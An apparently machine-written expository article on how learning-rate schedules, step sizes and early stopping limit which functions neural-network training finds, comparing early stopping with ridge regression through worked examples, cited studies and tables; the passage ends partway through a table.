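# Step size as capacity control: how the learning-rate schedule limits which functions training can find

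## Training by gradient steps, and what limits what a model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. The usual method takes many small steps. Each step computes how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far they move. The learning-rate schedule is the sequence of step sizes in a training run, including when the run stops.

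Engineers mostly choose a learning-rate schedule to make training fast and stable. But the schedule may also help determine which functions training finds, out of the far larger set that a large network can represent. If so, it helps limit the complexity of what the model learns, which statisticians have usually done with smaller models or explicit penalties.

### Thirty noisy points

A good small example comes from scikit-learn's *Underfitting vs. Overfitting*, a tutorial page for a Python library. The true curve is cos(1.5πx) for x between 0 and 1: it starts at 1, dips to −1 two thirds of the way along and climbs back to 0. The tutorial's code picks 30 random positions, takes the height of the curve at each, and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The task is to recover the curve from those 30 points, using a polynomial of some chosen degree d:

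f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d x^d

The features are the fixed powers of x, and training changes only the weights w. In a neural network, the features also depend on the parameters, which makes the network's behaviour much harder to work out, but the update rule is the same.

The training loss measures how badly the curve misses the points. For n points with heights yᵢ, a common choice is half the average squared miss:

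L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of this loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent steps against the slope, with η as the step size:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

The simplest polynomial is a flat line at height w₀. The gradient of the loss with respect to w₀ is w₀ minus the average height of the points. With a step size of 0.1, each step moves the line a tenth of the remaining distance to the average, and with a step size of 1, the line reaches the average in one step.

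With millions of examples, computing the full gradient for every step would be too slow. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random sample instead, a mini-batch of B examples, where B is the batch size and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i alone:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η (1/B) Σ_{i in batch} ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ)

With 30 points and a batch size of 5, one pass through the data gives six updates. The mini-batch gradient is right on average but noisy, and the noise doesn't vanish at the best fit. A flat line already at the average height will still jump up when the next five points happen to be high. Larger batches average out more of this noise. Smaller steps also reduce the jitter but slow progress.

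Shrinking the steps over time avoids the trade-off, at least in this toy case. If the batch size is 1 and the k-th step has size 1/k, the flat line's height after k steps is exactly the average of the k points used so far. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the study of such schedules to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro, who set out conditions under which a noisy procedure with decaying steps converges.

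### The common schedules

A constant step size is the simplest schedule, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard complaint about it: a rate large enough for quick early progress is usually too large for the parameters to settle near a minimum. Step decay multiplies the rate by a fixed factor every so many steps. Cosine decay lowers it smoothly instead. With a peak rate η_max, a final rate η_min, a run of T steps and a warm-up of T_w steps, the formula in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is, for t after the warm-up:

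ηₜ = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − T_w)/(T − T_w)))

The final learning rate is often zero. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) notes that a tenth of the peak rate is also common for language models.

Warm-up is a short period at the start of training when the learning rate rises linearly from near zero to its peak. It is used because early gradients can be large and unreliable. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), the gradual start also lets the model tolerate a higher peak rate.

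The cosine formula contains T, so anyone using it has to fix the length of the run in advance. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) gives this as the reason for a newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, which large language-model projects have since adopted. This schedule warms up the rate, holds it constant for a long stretch, and then decays it whenever the engineers want a finished model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a run that warmed up over 2,000 steps and then held the rate constant. When the team needed a finished model, they branched off a copy and decayed only the copy's rate to zero, so the main run could continue unchanged.

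The table shows the step size as a fraction of its peak at four points in a run, excluding the warm-up. The step-decay row follows a pattern from *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, with drops at 80% and 90% of the run. The last row uses the proportions in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), where the decay takes up the final quarter of the run.

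| Schedule | 25% | 50% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step decay | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Cosine to zero | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Constant, then linear decay to zero | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

### Fitting the points and fitting the curve

The goal of training is a low test loss, which is the same average error as the training loss but measured on new points from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. A model underfits when it misses the pattern even on the training points. It overfits when it fits the random errors in those points along with the curve, which makes the training loss low but the gap large.

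The scikit-learn tutorial shows both underfitting and overfitting. To estimate the error on new points, the tutorial fits each model ten times, each time on nine tenths of the data, and measures the mean squared error on the remaining tenth. A straight line underfits, with an error of 0.41. A polynomial of degree 4 has an error of 0.043, not far above the 0.01 that random noise alone would produce. A polynomial of degree 15 overfits, with an error of 182 million.

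Nearly all of the error in that last figure comes from one of the ten rounds, almost certainly one that hid a block of points at an end. The code sorts the points from left to right and hides them in blocks of three neighbours, so in two rounds the polynomial has to extrapolate past the last point it was fitted to. The standard deviation across the ten rounds is 546 million, three times the mean, and ten numbers have that ratio when one of them makes up practically the whole total. Degree 15 does overfit, but it isn't off by hundreds of millions everywhere.

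Interpolation is the extreme case. A polynomial of degree 29 has 30 weights and can pass through all 30 points exactly, including their random errors. The training loss is then zero, so the gap equals the test loss. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that when a model can fit arbitrary labels, a low training error doesn't guarantee a low test error, but it doesn't imply a high one either. Deep networks are models of this kind, and they often predict well in practice.

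One classical remedy for overfitting is a smaller model, which here means a lower degree. The other is to keep the large model and add an explicit penalty to the training loss. Ridge regression penalises the squared size of the weights:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Z is the table of features, with one row per point and one column per power of x, the minimiser has a closed form, where I is the identity matrix:

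w = (ZᵀZ + nλI)⁻¹ Zᵀy

This solution is unique for any λ above zero, even when the model has more weights than data points. In neural networks, the penalty is usually called weight decay because it shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step of gradient descent.

### Curvature, and strong and weak patterns

The effect of a given step size depends on how sharply the loss curves. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, start from a one-dimensional parabola, L(x) = ½Sx², whose curvature is S. Its slope at x is Sx, so one step of gradient descent with step size η turns x into (1 − ηS)x. Suppose S is 10. A step size of 0.05 halves the distance to the minimum each time. A step size of 0.15 overshoots the minimum but still halves the distance. At 0.25, each step lands one and a half times as far from the minimum as it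 started, so repeated steps diverge. In general, gradient descent on this parabola diverges when S exceeds 2/η.

With many parameters, S is replaced by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how the slope along each parameter changes as any parameter moves. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the loss behaves locally like a separate parabola, whose curvature is the corresponding eigenvalue. Sharpness, in the strict sense used in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), is the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian. The Hessian is the same everywhere when fitting a polynomial with a squared loss, but a neural network's Hessian changes as the parameters move, so some solutions are sharper than others.

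In least squares the Hessian is ZᵀZ/n, which depends on the x-values of the data points but not on their heights. Fitting a straight line w₀ + w₁x to points spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives eigenvalues of about 1.27 and 0.066. Moving the weights in the direction of the larger eigenvalue raises the intercept and the slope together, which lifts the whole line. Moving them in the direction of the smaller one raises one weight while lowering the other, which tilts the line around a pivot near the middle. Each eigenvalue is the average squared change in the line's height at the data points when the weights move one unit in that direction, so lifting the line changes the predictions much more than tilting it does.

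Under gradient descent, the error along each of these directions shrinks independently. Grosse's lecture notes *A Toy Model* show that with step size η, the distance from the best fit along a direction with eigenvalue s is (1 − ηs)ᵏ times the starting distance after k steps. With a step size of 0.5, the lifting error falls below 1% of its starting value in 5 steps, while the tilting error takes 138. A polynomial of degree 15 also has directions with eigenvalues of a millionth or less, in which large changes to the weights nearly cancel out at the data points. At the same step size, the error along a direction with an eigenvalue of a millionth takes about 1.4 million steps to halve.

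Random errors in the data affect the fitted weights most in those directions. If the errors have standard deviation σ, noise alone gives the best-fitting weight along a direction with eigenvalue s a standard deviation of σ/√(ns). For the 30 points, this is 0.016 for lifting, 0.07 for tilting and about 18 for a direction with eigenvalue one millionth. A change of 18 along that last direction barely alters the fit at the training points but can alter it enormously just beyond them, which is why a degree-15 fit does so badly on a hidden end block. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an interactive essay on optimisation, calls it a convenient coincidence that the slowest directions are also the most sensitive to noise.

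Large eigenvalues therefore mark strong patterns, which the data determine well, and small eigenvalues mark weak ones. Strong patterns are often the real ones. In one of Grosse's examples, every input is a separate noisy reading of one hidden quantity. The readings rise and fall together, which gives a single large eigenvalue for the signal and small ones for the noise. But a weak pattern can be real too. The straight line that best fits the cosine curve has a slope of about −1.8, and nearly all of that slope lies in the slow tilting direction. By the time gradient descent, starting from zero with a step size of 0.5, has finished lifting the line, it has covered only about 15% of the tilt.

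Ridge regression also acts on each direction separately, multiplying the unpenalised weight by s/(s + λ). The restriction is explicit in this formula. With λ = 0.01, ridge regression keeps 99% of the lifting, 87% of the tilting, and about 0.01% of the direction whose eigenvalue is one millionth.

Without a penalty, the training loss may not determine a unique solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the usual situation in large networks, where the parameters far outnumber the examples and a high-dimensional set of parameter values can fit the labels exactly. Some of these solutions predict terribly. In *Implicit Regularization*, Sutherland (2023) stresses that the choice of algorithm affects which solution training reaches, much as an explicit penalty would. For least squares, she proves that gradient descent from a given starting point converges to the same interpolating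 solution for every sufficiently small constant step size, so the step size doesn't affect the result if training runs long enough. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, since its curvature and features both change during training. The set of functions that a training procedure can actually reach, its effective capacity, may be far smaller than the set the network can represent. How much does the schedule affect which function a network learns when there is no added penalty and the network could fit any labels?

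## Effective capacity: the functions a training procedure can reach

Experiments from 2014 and 2016 contradicted the expectation that larger networks overfit more easily, and turned researchers' attention to the training procedure. That expectation came from the traditional practice of measuring a network's capacity by its size, since more weights let a network represent more functions.

### Why size is a poor measure

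For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They added no explicit penalty and lowered the step size by 1% after each pass through the data. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit all 50,000 training labels. The test error kept falling as the network grew beyond that size, and it didn't rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images. This contradicts the classical view, on which further units could only add overfitting because they couldn't lower the training error. In a smaller version with 2,000 training images, they randomised 5% of the labels, and larger networks still did better.

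Most of the solutions that fit the data would overfit badly, so Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that the optimiser was biasing training towards simple ones. The learning-rate schedule probably doesn't explain this bias, because they saw almost identical behaviour with batch conjugate gradient. That method uses the full gradient, so it has no mini-batch noise, and it normally chooses the length of each step by a search instead of following a preset schedule.

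In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every training label replaced by a random one, which leaves no pattern to learn. They kept the schedule and all other settings from ordinary training. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent, without weight decay or random cropping of the images. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, and the other two are plain networks with layers of 512 units.

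| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any tuning. Explicit penalties explained little of the difference between good and bad generalisation. Weight decay raised Inception's test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 86.03%, although it stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels.

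When Inception is trained on true labels, its accuracy is about 14 points lower on test data than on training data. With random labels, the gap is about 90 points. Both runs use the same network and schedule, so any capacity measure computed from those two alone is the same for both and can't explain why one generalises and the other doesn't.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) repeats the long-standing warning that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models.

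### What counts as reachable

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave effective capacity an exact definition. It belongs to a fully specified procedure A, whereas representational capacity, the set of functions a network can represent, doesn't depend on training. Their example is to train LeNet, an early convolutional network, for 100 passes with stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01. Its effective capacity is

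EC(A) = { h : there is some dataset D with h ∈ A(D) }

Here h is a function, and A(D) is the set of functions the procedure can return when it trains on D. A(D) can have many members because the starting weights and the order of mini-batches are random. Doubling the step size gives a different procedure, which may have a different effective capacity.

Because the definition requires only that training reach a function on some dataset, the effective capacity can be large even when training is severely restricted on any given dataset. In the straight-line fit with eigenvalues of 1.27 for lifting and 0.066 for tilting, one gradient descent step of size 0.5 from zero weights produces a line with only 64% of the best fit's lift and 3.3% of its tilt. The effective capacity still contains every straight line, because the step lands exactly on a given line if the data points are chosen so that their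 best fit has 1.6 times that line's lift and 30 times its tilt.

For a fixed dataset D, A(D) contains exactly one line, because the procedure has no randomness. A different step size gives a different line. So a schedule can change the result on every real dataset without removing any function from the effective capacity.

Classification limits this trick, since labels come from a fixed list and nobody can make them 30 times larger. Two related definitions count how many labelled examples a procedure can fit. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, define effective model complexity for a source of data P and a tolerance ε:

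EMC(A) = max { n : E[training error of A on n examples from P] ≤ ε }

The symbol E stands for the average over random training sets, and they use ε = 0.1. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, demand more. Their capacity for a training budget t is

C_t = sup { n : for every labelling of n inputs, some result of A within budget t fits it exactly }

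Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and a procedure can separate two classes only with a straight line. If a straight line separates the true classes, the procedure can fit any number of examples, so its effective model complexity has no upper limit. But any four points have some labelling that no straight line separates, so C_t is at most three. The two measures differ because effective model complexity is an average over realistic data, while C_t requires the procedure to fit every labelling.

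Longer training raises effective model complexity, and Nakkiran and colleagues show that this can help or hurt. They trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. The test error fell, rose around the point where the network could just fit its training set, and then fell again. They conjecture that extra complexity lowers the test error everywhere except near that point. If so, limiting capacity through the schedule would help only in a fairly narrow range of cases and do harm elsewhere. They call the hypothesis informal and have no principled way to choose ε or say how wide the range is.

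Anagnostidis and colleagues also tested how much a network can memorise in a fixed training time. They made altered copies of every CIFAR-10 image and gave each copy its own random label. With enough copies, a standard convolutional network could no longer fit the labels within 980,000 steps. They didn't vary the number of steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the run was too short or the network too small.

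Arpit and colleagues themselves doubted that limited training explains why networks generalise. Ordinary training fits pure noise with little extra effort, so even effective capacity may be too large for classical theory, which tries to bound the error of every reachable function at once. To compare real images with noise, they trained a network on each for one pass from 100 random starts. On real images, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and many others wrongly in nearly every run. On noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Adding data also lengthened the time to a perfect fit far more for noise than for real images. They concluded that a notion of effective capacity that ignores the dataset is unlikely to explain generalisation.

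### What "the schedule controls capacity" could mean

One premise of the claim is that the network can represent functions that fit the training labels and still predict badly. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights, which can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. If only some of those points are used for training, the network can fit the true labels on them and wrong labels on the rest. Another premise is that training tends to avoid such functions, as the test accuracies on true labels suggest.

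For the learning-rate schedule to act as useful capacity control, changing it with everything else held fixed must change which functions training finds. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) lists the learning rate, stopping condition, starting weights and update rule among the choices that lead to different solutions. The change must also favour functions that generalise. A schedule that also prevents training from learning the real pattern over-regularises.

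The premise about the schedule is the crux, and it has three readings.

**Exclusion** means that some functions are unreachable under one schedule and reachable under another. The evidence would be a set of labels that the same network fits under one schedule but never under the other, however long it trains and however many random starts it gets. Failed runs can suggest this but can't prove it, since the next run might succeed. A proof has to come from the update rule, as with the parabola, where gradient descent with step size η can't settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η. In the random-label experiments, networks memorised noise under ordinary schedules, which rules out a broad form of exclusion.

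Two schedules differ in preference when they can reach the same functions but return them with different frequencies. One can detect this by training many networks under each schedule, stopping them at the same training loss, and comparing the functions they compute. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes a similar preference that comes from model size. As a network grows, flat solutions take up more of the space of weights, so training finds them more easily, although the bad solutions still exist. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) reviews several results in which step size changes the solution. In one, stochastic gradient descent with large steps learns a weak feature that it barely learns with small steps, provided that the errors on examples with a stronger feature persist.

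With delay, both schedules pass through the same functions at different speeds. If both runs stop after the same number of steps, delay looks just like exclusion, because the slower run hasn't reached the later functions yet. Extending the slower run or comparing the two at equal training loss would remove the difference.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, compared step sizes at equal training loss. They trained small networks on artificial data with an optimiser similar to Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to its recent gradients. Runs with the largest step size, ten times the smallest, ended with a training loss of 0.003, against 0.208 for the smallest. Their 95th percentile of test loss was higher, at 2.69 against 1.11. But when each run's training loss was near 0.3, that percentile was between 1.01 and 1.03 for every step size.

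This favours the delay explanation, at least for the early part of training. The researchers compared the runs at a training loss of 0.3 so that they could include the slowest one. The fastest run went on to reach a loss a hundred times lower, and the comparison can't detect any difference that arose after 0.3.

### Halving the step size

If the step size only delays training, training should follow the same path when the step size is halved and the number of steps doubled, because the sum of the step sizes (the intrinsic time) stays the same.

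Write g for the gradient at the current weights w, and H for the Hessian. One full step of gradient descent leads to w − ηg. After the first half-step, the gradient has changed to about g − (η/2)Hg, so two half-steps lead to

w − ηg + (η²/4)Hg

The difference from the full step is (η²/4)Hg, up to terms in η³. Each halving of η makes this difference about four times smaller, while the number of steps only doubles. On a smooth loss, repeated halving therefore brings the whole path closer and closer to a fixed curve called gradient flow, where τ is the intrinsic time:

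dw/dτ = −∇L(w)

The step size does not appear in the gradient flow equation. *When Does Learning Renormalize?* (2025) proves a related result, that multiplying the loss by a constant makes gradient flow run faster or slower along the same path. Multiplying the step size has the same effect, so a schedule that varies the step size only changes the speed along the way. If every schedule approximated gradient flow and every run continued until it converged, the schedule would not affect which function training finds. Any effect must therefore come from a finite training budget, the finite size of the steps, or noise.

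With a fixed number of steps, halving the step size halves the intrinsic time covered, so training stops earlier on the same path. The schedule then affects the result only by determining where training stops. A longer run with smaller steps would reach the same point as the original run.

Finite steps can take training off the gradient-flow path. On a parabola with curvature 10, gradient descent diverges with a step size of 0.25 but converges with 0.125. The effect is milder in neural networks. *Edge Flow* (2026) plots the training loss of a small network against intrinsic time for several step sizes η. The curves overlap at first, but each one separates when its run enters the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers around 2/η. Runs with larger step sizes enter it sooner.

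*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compares the solutions that gradient descent and gradient flow reach when training small networks on 5,000-image subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the steps are small enough to stay below the edge of stability, the two solutions have about the same sharpness and weight size, though their individual weights can still differ noticeably. Beyond the edge, the gradient descent solution moves further from the gradient flow solution as the step size grows.

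Halving the step size also changes the mini-batch noise. Suppose the gradient of a single example has variance σ² along some direction, and each batch holds B examples. A full step of size η adds noise with variance η²σ²/B. Two half-steps with independent batches add 2(η/2)²σ²/B, which is half as much. Also halving the batch size restores the original variance and keeps the total number of examples the same. An experiment that halves the step size and the batch size while doubling the number of steps can therefore approximately isolate the effect of finite step size.

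*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same split to model the loss curve for small step sizes. One part depends only on intrinsic time and is the same for every schedule. The other part is the extra loss from gradient noise, which depends on recent step sizes.

Changing the size of the noise doesn't necessarily change the solution. *Learning the identity* (2026) reports training a two-layer network ten times with each combination of three step sizes and three batch sizes, each spanning a factor of four. As measured by the first layer's weights, training approached the same predicted solution with all nine combinations and kept fluctuating around it. Larger steps and smaller batches only made the fluctuations bigger. Averaged over the last quarter of training, the weight measurements were within 5% of the prediction in every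 setting.

Adam complicates the halving test because its memory is measured in steps. At a common setting, its running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. Halving the step size halves the intrinsic time those steps cover, so the test also changes the optimiser's memory.

### The claim about optimisers in general

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that a model's architecture and size limit the functions it can represent, and that the optimiser, the data and the rest of the training procedure limit which of those functions it can reach. They conclude that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed.

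One of their examples is the recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. In theory, such networks can perform any computation, but gradients can shrink almost to nothing as they pass back through a long sequence, so training may never find some of those computations. This is an argument for exclusion, though they offer it as a possibility and don't test it.

They also consider the objection that redefining a model's parameters could have the same effects as a new optimiser. They don't dispute this, but reply that the optimiser is sometimes easier to change, especially when the model has already been trained.

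Most of their evidence concerns preconditioners, which multiply the gradient by a matrix P:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηP∇L(wₜ)

A step size only rescales the gradient, but a preconditioner P can also change its direction. As the step size shrinks to zero, training approaches dw/dτ = −P∇L(w), which still contains P. The preconditioner can therefore change the path training takes even in this limit, where the step size no longer affects it.

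In one experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on, without returning to earlier pairs. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, an optimiser whose preconditioner also accounts for interactions between weights, it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's step size didn't reduce the forgetting.

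## Early stopping and the sum of the step sizes

Stopping a run early is the simplest way for a schedule to limit what a model learns. For least squares, an exact formula gives the effect. A short run restricts the fit in nearly the same way as a ridge penalty, and when the steps are small, the strength of the restriction depends only on the sum of the step sizes.

### The share fitted in each direction

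Suppose gradient descent starts with every weight at zero. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue s, let a be the best-fitting weight. The error starts at −a and each step multiplies it by 1 − ηs, so after t steps the weight has reached

a [1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ]

The bracketed term is the share of the best fit that training has reached in that direction. Statisticians call a function like this a spectral filter because it lets through the directions with large eigenvalues and holds back the rest.

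If the step size varies, each step contributes its own factor. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, work with this general form, which holds for any schedule:

share = 1 − (1 − η₁s)(1 − η₂s)…(1 − ηₜs)

When every ηₖs is small, each factor is close to e^(−ηₖs). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the order and size of the individual steps drop out:

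share ≈ 1 − e^(−sτ), where τ = η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₜ

This τ is the intrinsic time, which equals ηt for a constant step size.

Ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ), which is about s/λ for eigenvalues far below λ. The early-stopping share is about sτ for eigenvalues far below 1/τ. These approximations agree if λ = 1/τ, and both shares are close to 1 for eigenvalues far above that value. So 1/(ηt), like the penalty λ, sets the eigenvalue around which the fit goes from slight to nearly complete.

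Here are the shares for three directions with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Procedure | Sum of step sizes | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1, 100 steps | 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| η = 0.05, 200 steps | 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| η falling evenly from 0.2 to 0, 100 steps | 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| η = 0.1, 1,000 steps | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
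| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The three schedules with a sum of 10 differ by at most about 0.001. With ten times as many steps, the weakest pattern reaches the point where the middle one was before.

A schedule can also limit the fit however long the run. If the k-th step has size 1/k², the step sizes never add up to more than π²/6, about 1.64. Sonthalia and colleagues derive closed formulas for schedules of this type, and under this schedule the shares level off at 1.00, 0.16 and 0.016. If the two weaker patterns are real, the schedule over-regularises and more steps won't help. The sum of steps of size 1/k has no limit, but it grows so slowly that reaching 100 would take about 10⁴³ steps.

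### How close early stopping comes to ridge

Stopping early helps because the best fit to the training data includes noise. Let a* be the true weight in some direction. Label noise with variance σ² scatters the best-fitting weight around a* with variance σ²/(ns). If training has fitted a share h, the expected squared error of the weight is

(1 − h)² a*² + h² σ²/(ns)

As h grows, the missing signal shrinks and the fitted noise increases. The error is smallest at h = s/(s + σ²/(n a*²)), which is a ridge share with λ = σ²/(n a*²). A single λ is therefore ideal if the true weights are equally large in every direction. Otherwise, each direction has its own ideal penalty, which neither method supplies exactly.

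Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, for infinitesimal steps and at every stopping time τ, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/τ. With x = sτ, early stopping leaves a share e^(−x) of the signal unfitted. This is never more than the 1/(1 + x) that ridge leaves, so its error from missed signal is no larger. Its fitted share, 1 − e^(−x), is at most 1.2985 times ridge's x/(1 + x). The error from noise is proportional to the square of the fitted share, so it is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.686 times ridge's.

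This argument treats each direction separately, so it needs no assumptions about the features or the true weights. It also covers predictions at the training inputs. New inputs may weight and mix the directions differently, and for new inputs Ali and colleagues could prove the bound only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. Under the same averaging, early stopping at its best time has at most 1.22 times the error of ridge at its best λ. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was only 1.0036.

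Early stopping amounts to ridge regression with a lighter penalty on strong patterns, whereas ordinary ridge applies the same penalty in every direction. To find the penalty q that ridge would need to match early stopping in a given direction, we set the early-stopping share equal to s/(s + q) and solve for q. For 100 steps at η = 0.1, q is 0.095 for the weakest of the three directions, 0.058 for the middle one and 0.00003 for the strongest. Ali and colleagues show that each gradient descent iterate exactly minimises a loss with such a penalty, provided the step size is below 1/s for the largest eigenvalue. Sonthalia and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for general schedules. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this known penalty to test a method for estimating hidden penalties in neural networks.

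### Better than ridge, but not always better than one pass

The lighter penalty on strong patterns can matter a great deal. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compare the methods by excess risk, which is the expected error on new data minus that of the best possible weights. If gradient descent stops when 1/(ηt) equals λ, its excess risk is at most a constant times that of ridge. This bound holds for any true weights, which settles the case that Ali and colleagues left open. However, the constant may exceed 1.69, and the proof needs stronger assumptions about the data.

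Ridge, however, can have a larger error than gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples n, even with the best possible λ. This happens when the true weights lie mostly in the strong directions. To fit those well, ridge needs a small λ, which lets in noise from the weak directions. In the table, ridge at λ = 0.1 misses 9% of the strongest pattern, compared with 0.003% for 100 steps of gradient descent. For eigenvalues that fall as 1/i² and true weights concentrated enough in the strongest directions, the rates of Wu and colleagues give an error of order n^(−8/9) for gradient descent and n^(−4/5) for ridge.

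Neither full-batch gradient descent nor one-pass stochastic gradient descent is better on every problem. A single pass ends when the data run out, so its intrinsic time has an upper limit, and on some problems that limit leaves too much of the signal unfitted. Wu and colleagues also found problems where one pass is far better. In their example with n training examples, one direction with eigenvalue n^(−0.9) carries all the signal, and at least n² − 1 other directions have tiny eigenvalues that add up to about 1. Full-batch gradient descent then has an excess risk of at least order n^(−0.2), whatever the stopping time, while one-pass training achieves order (log n)/n. For a million examples, ignoring constants, these are about 0.06 and 0.00001.

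The signal-free directions cause the harm because there are so many of them that nearly every training example has one almost to itself. Full-batch training can use these directions to memorise each label separately, and the memorised part of a label no longer pushes the useful weight towards its true value. This acts like an extra ridge penalty of about 1/n that longer training can't remove, and it happens even when the labels contain no noise. In a single pass, memorising one example barely changes the predictions for the next, so the useful weight keeps moving towards its true value.

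So two runs with similar step sizes can still learn different functions, depending on whether they reuse examples. Wu and colleagues show that gradient descent does at least as well as one-pass stochastic gradient descent, up to a constant factor, when the eigenvalues fall quickly and without a long flat tail, as in an exact power law.

All of these comparisons depend on the exact formulas for least squares, but weaker results hold for other losses. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for smooth convex problems in general, the weights along the gradient descent path and the ridge path differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a more general way to connect early-stopped methods to explicit penalties, but its bounds are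 coarser. Neither result applies directly to neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

### Tuning the step size or the number of passes

If only the sum matters, an engineer can control the fit by changing either the step size or the length of the run. Lin, Camoriano and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties and Implicit Regularization for Multiple Passes SGM*, proved a version of this for stochastic gradient descent. Their model is linear in fixed features, with a convex loss, and each step uses one randomly chosen example. For smooth losses such as the logistic loss, they bound the expected loss of the averaged weights on new data. It exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times

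τ/n + (η₁² + … + ηₜ²)/τ + (1/τ)^β

The sample error, τ/n, comes from training on n particular examples. Its bound follows from algorithmic stability, which measures how little the result changes when one training example changes. Longer training increases each example's influence on the result, and more data reduces it.

The computational error, (η₁² + … + ηₜ²)/τ, comes from taking noisy steps of finite size. With a constant step size it equals η, so running longer doesn't reduce it.

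The approximation error, (1/τ)^β, is the error that remains because the weights have not moved far enough from zero. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, measures how hard the target is to reach. It comes from a condition on ridge regression that adding a penalty of strength λ to the expected loss raises its minimum by at most a constant times λ^β. In the bound, 1/τ replaces λ. If weights of finite size achieve the lowest possible loss, β is 1. It can be smaller if the loss only approaches that value as the weights grow without limit.

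The sample error grows with τ and the approximation error shrinks, and they balance at τ = n^(1/(1+β)). For a million examples and β = ½, they balance at an intrinsic time of 10,000, where both terms are 0.01. The table shows four ways to reach this intrinsic time, each from a different corollary of the theorem, with all constants set to 1.

| Size of the k-th step | Steps | Passes | Sum of step sizes |
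|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1/√k | 100 million | 100 | about 20,000 |
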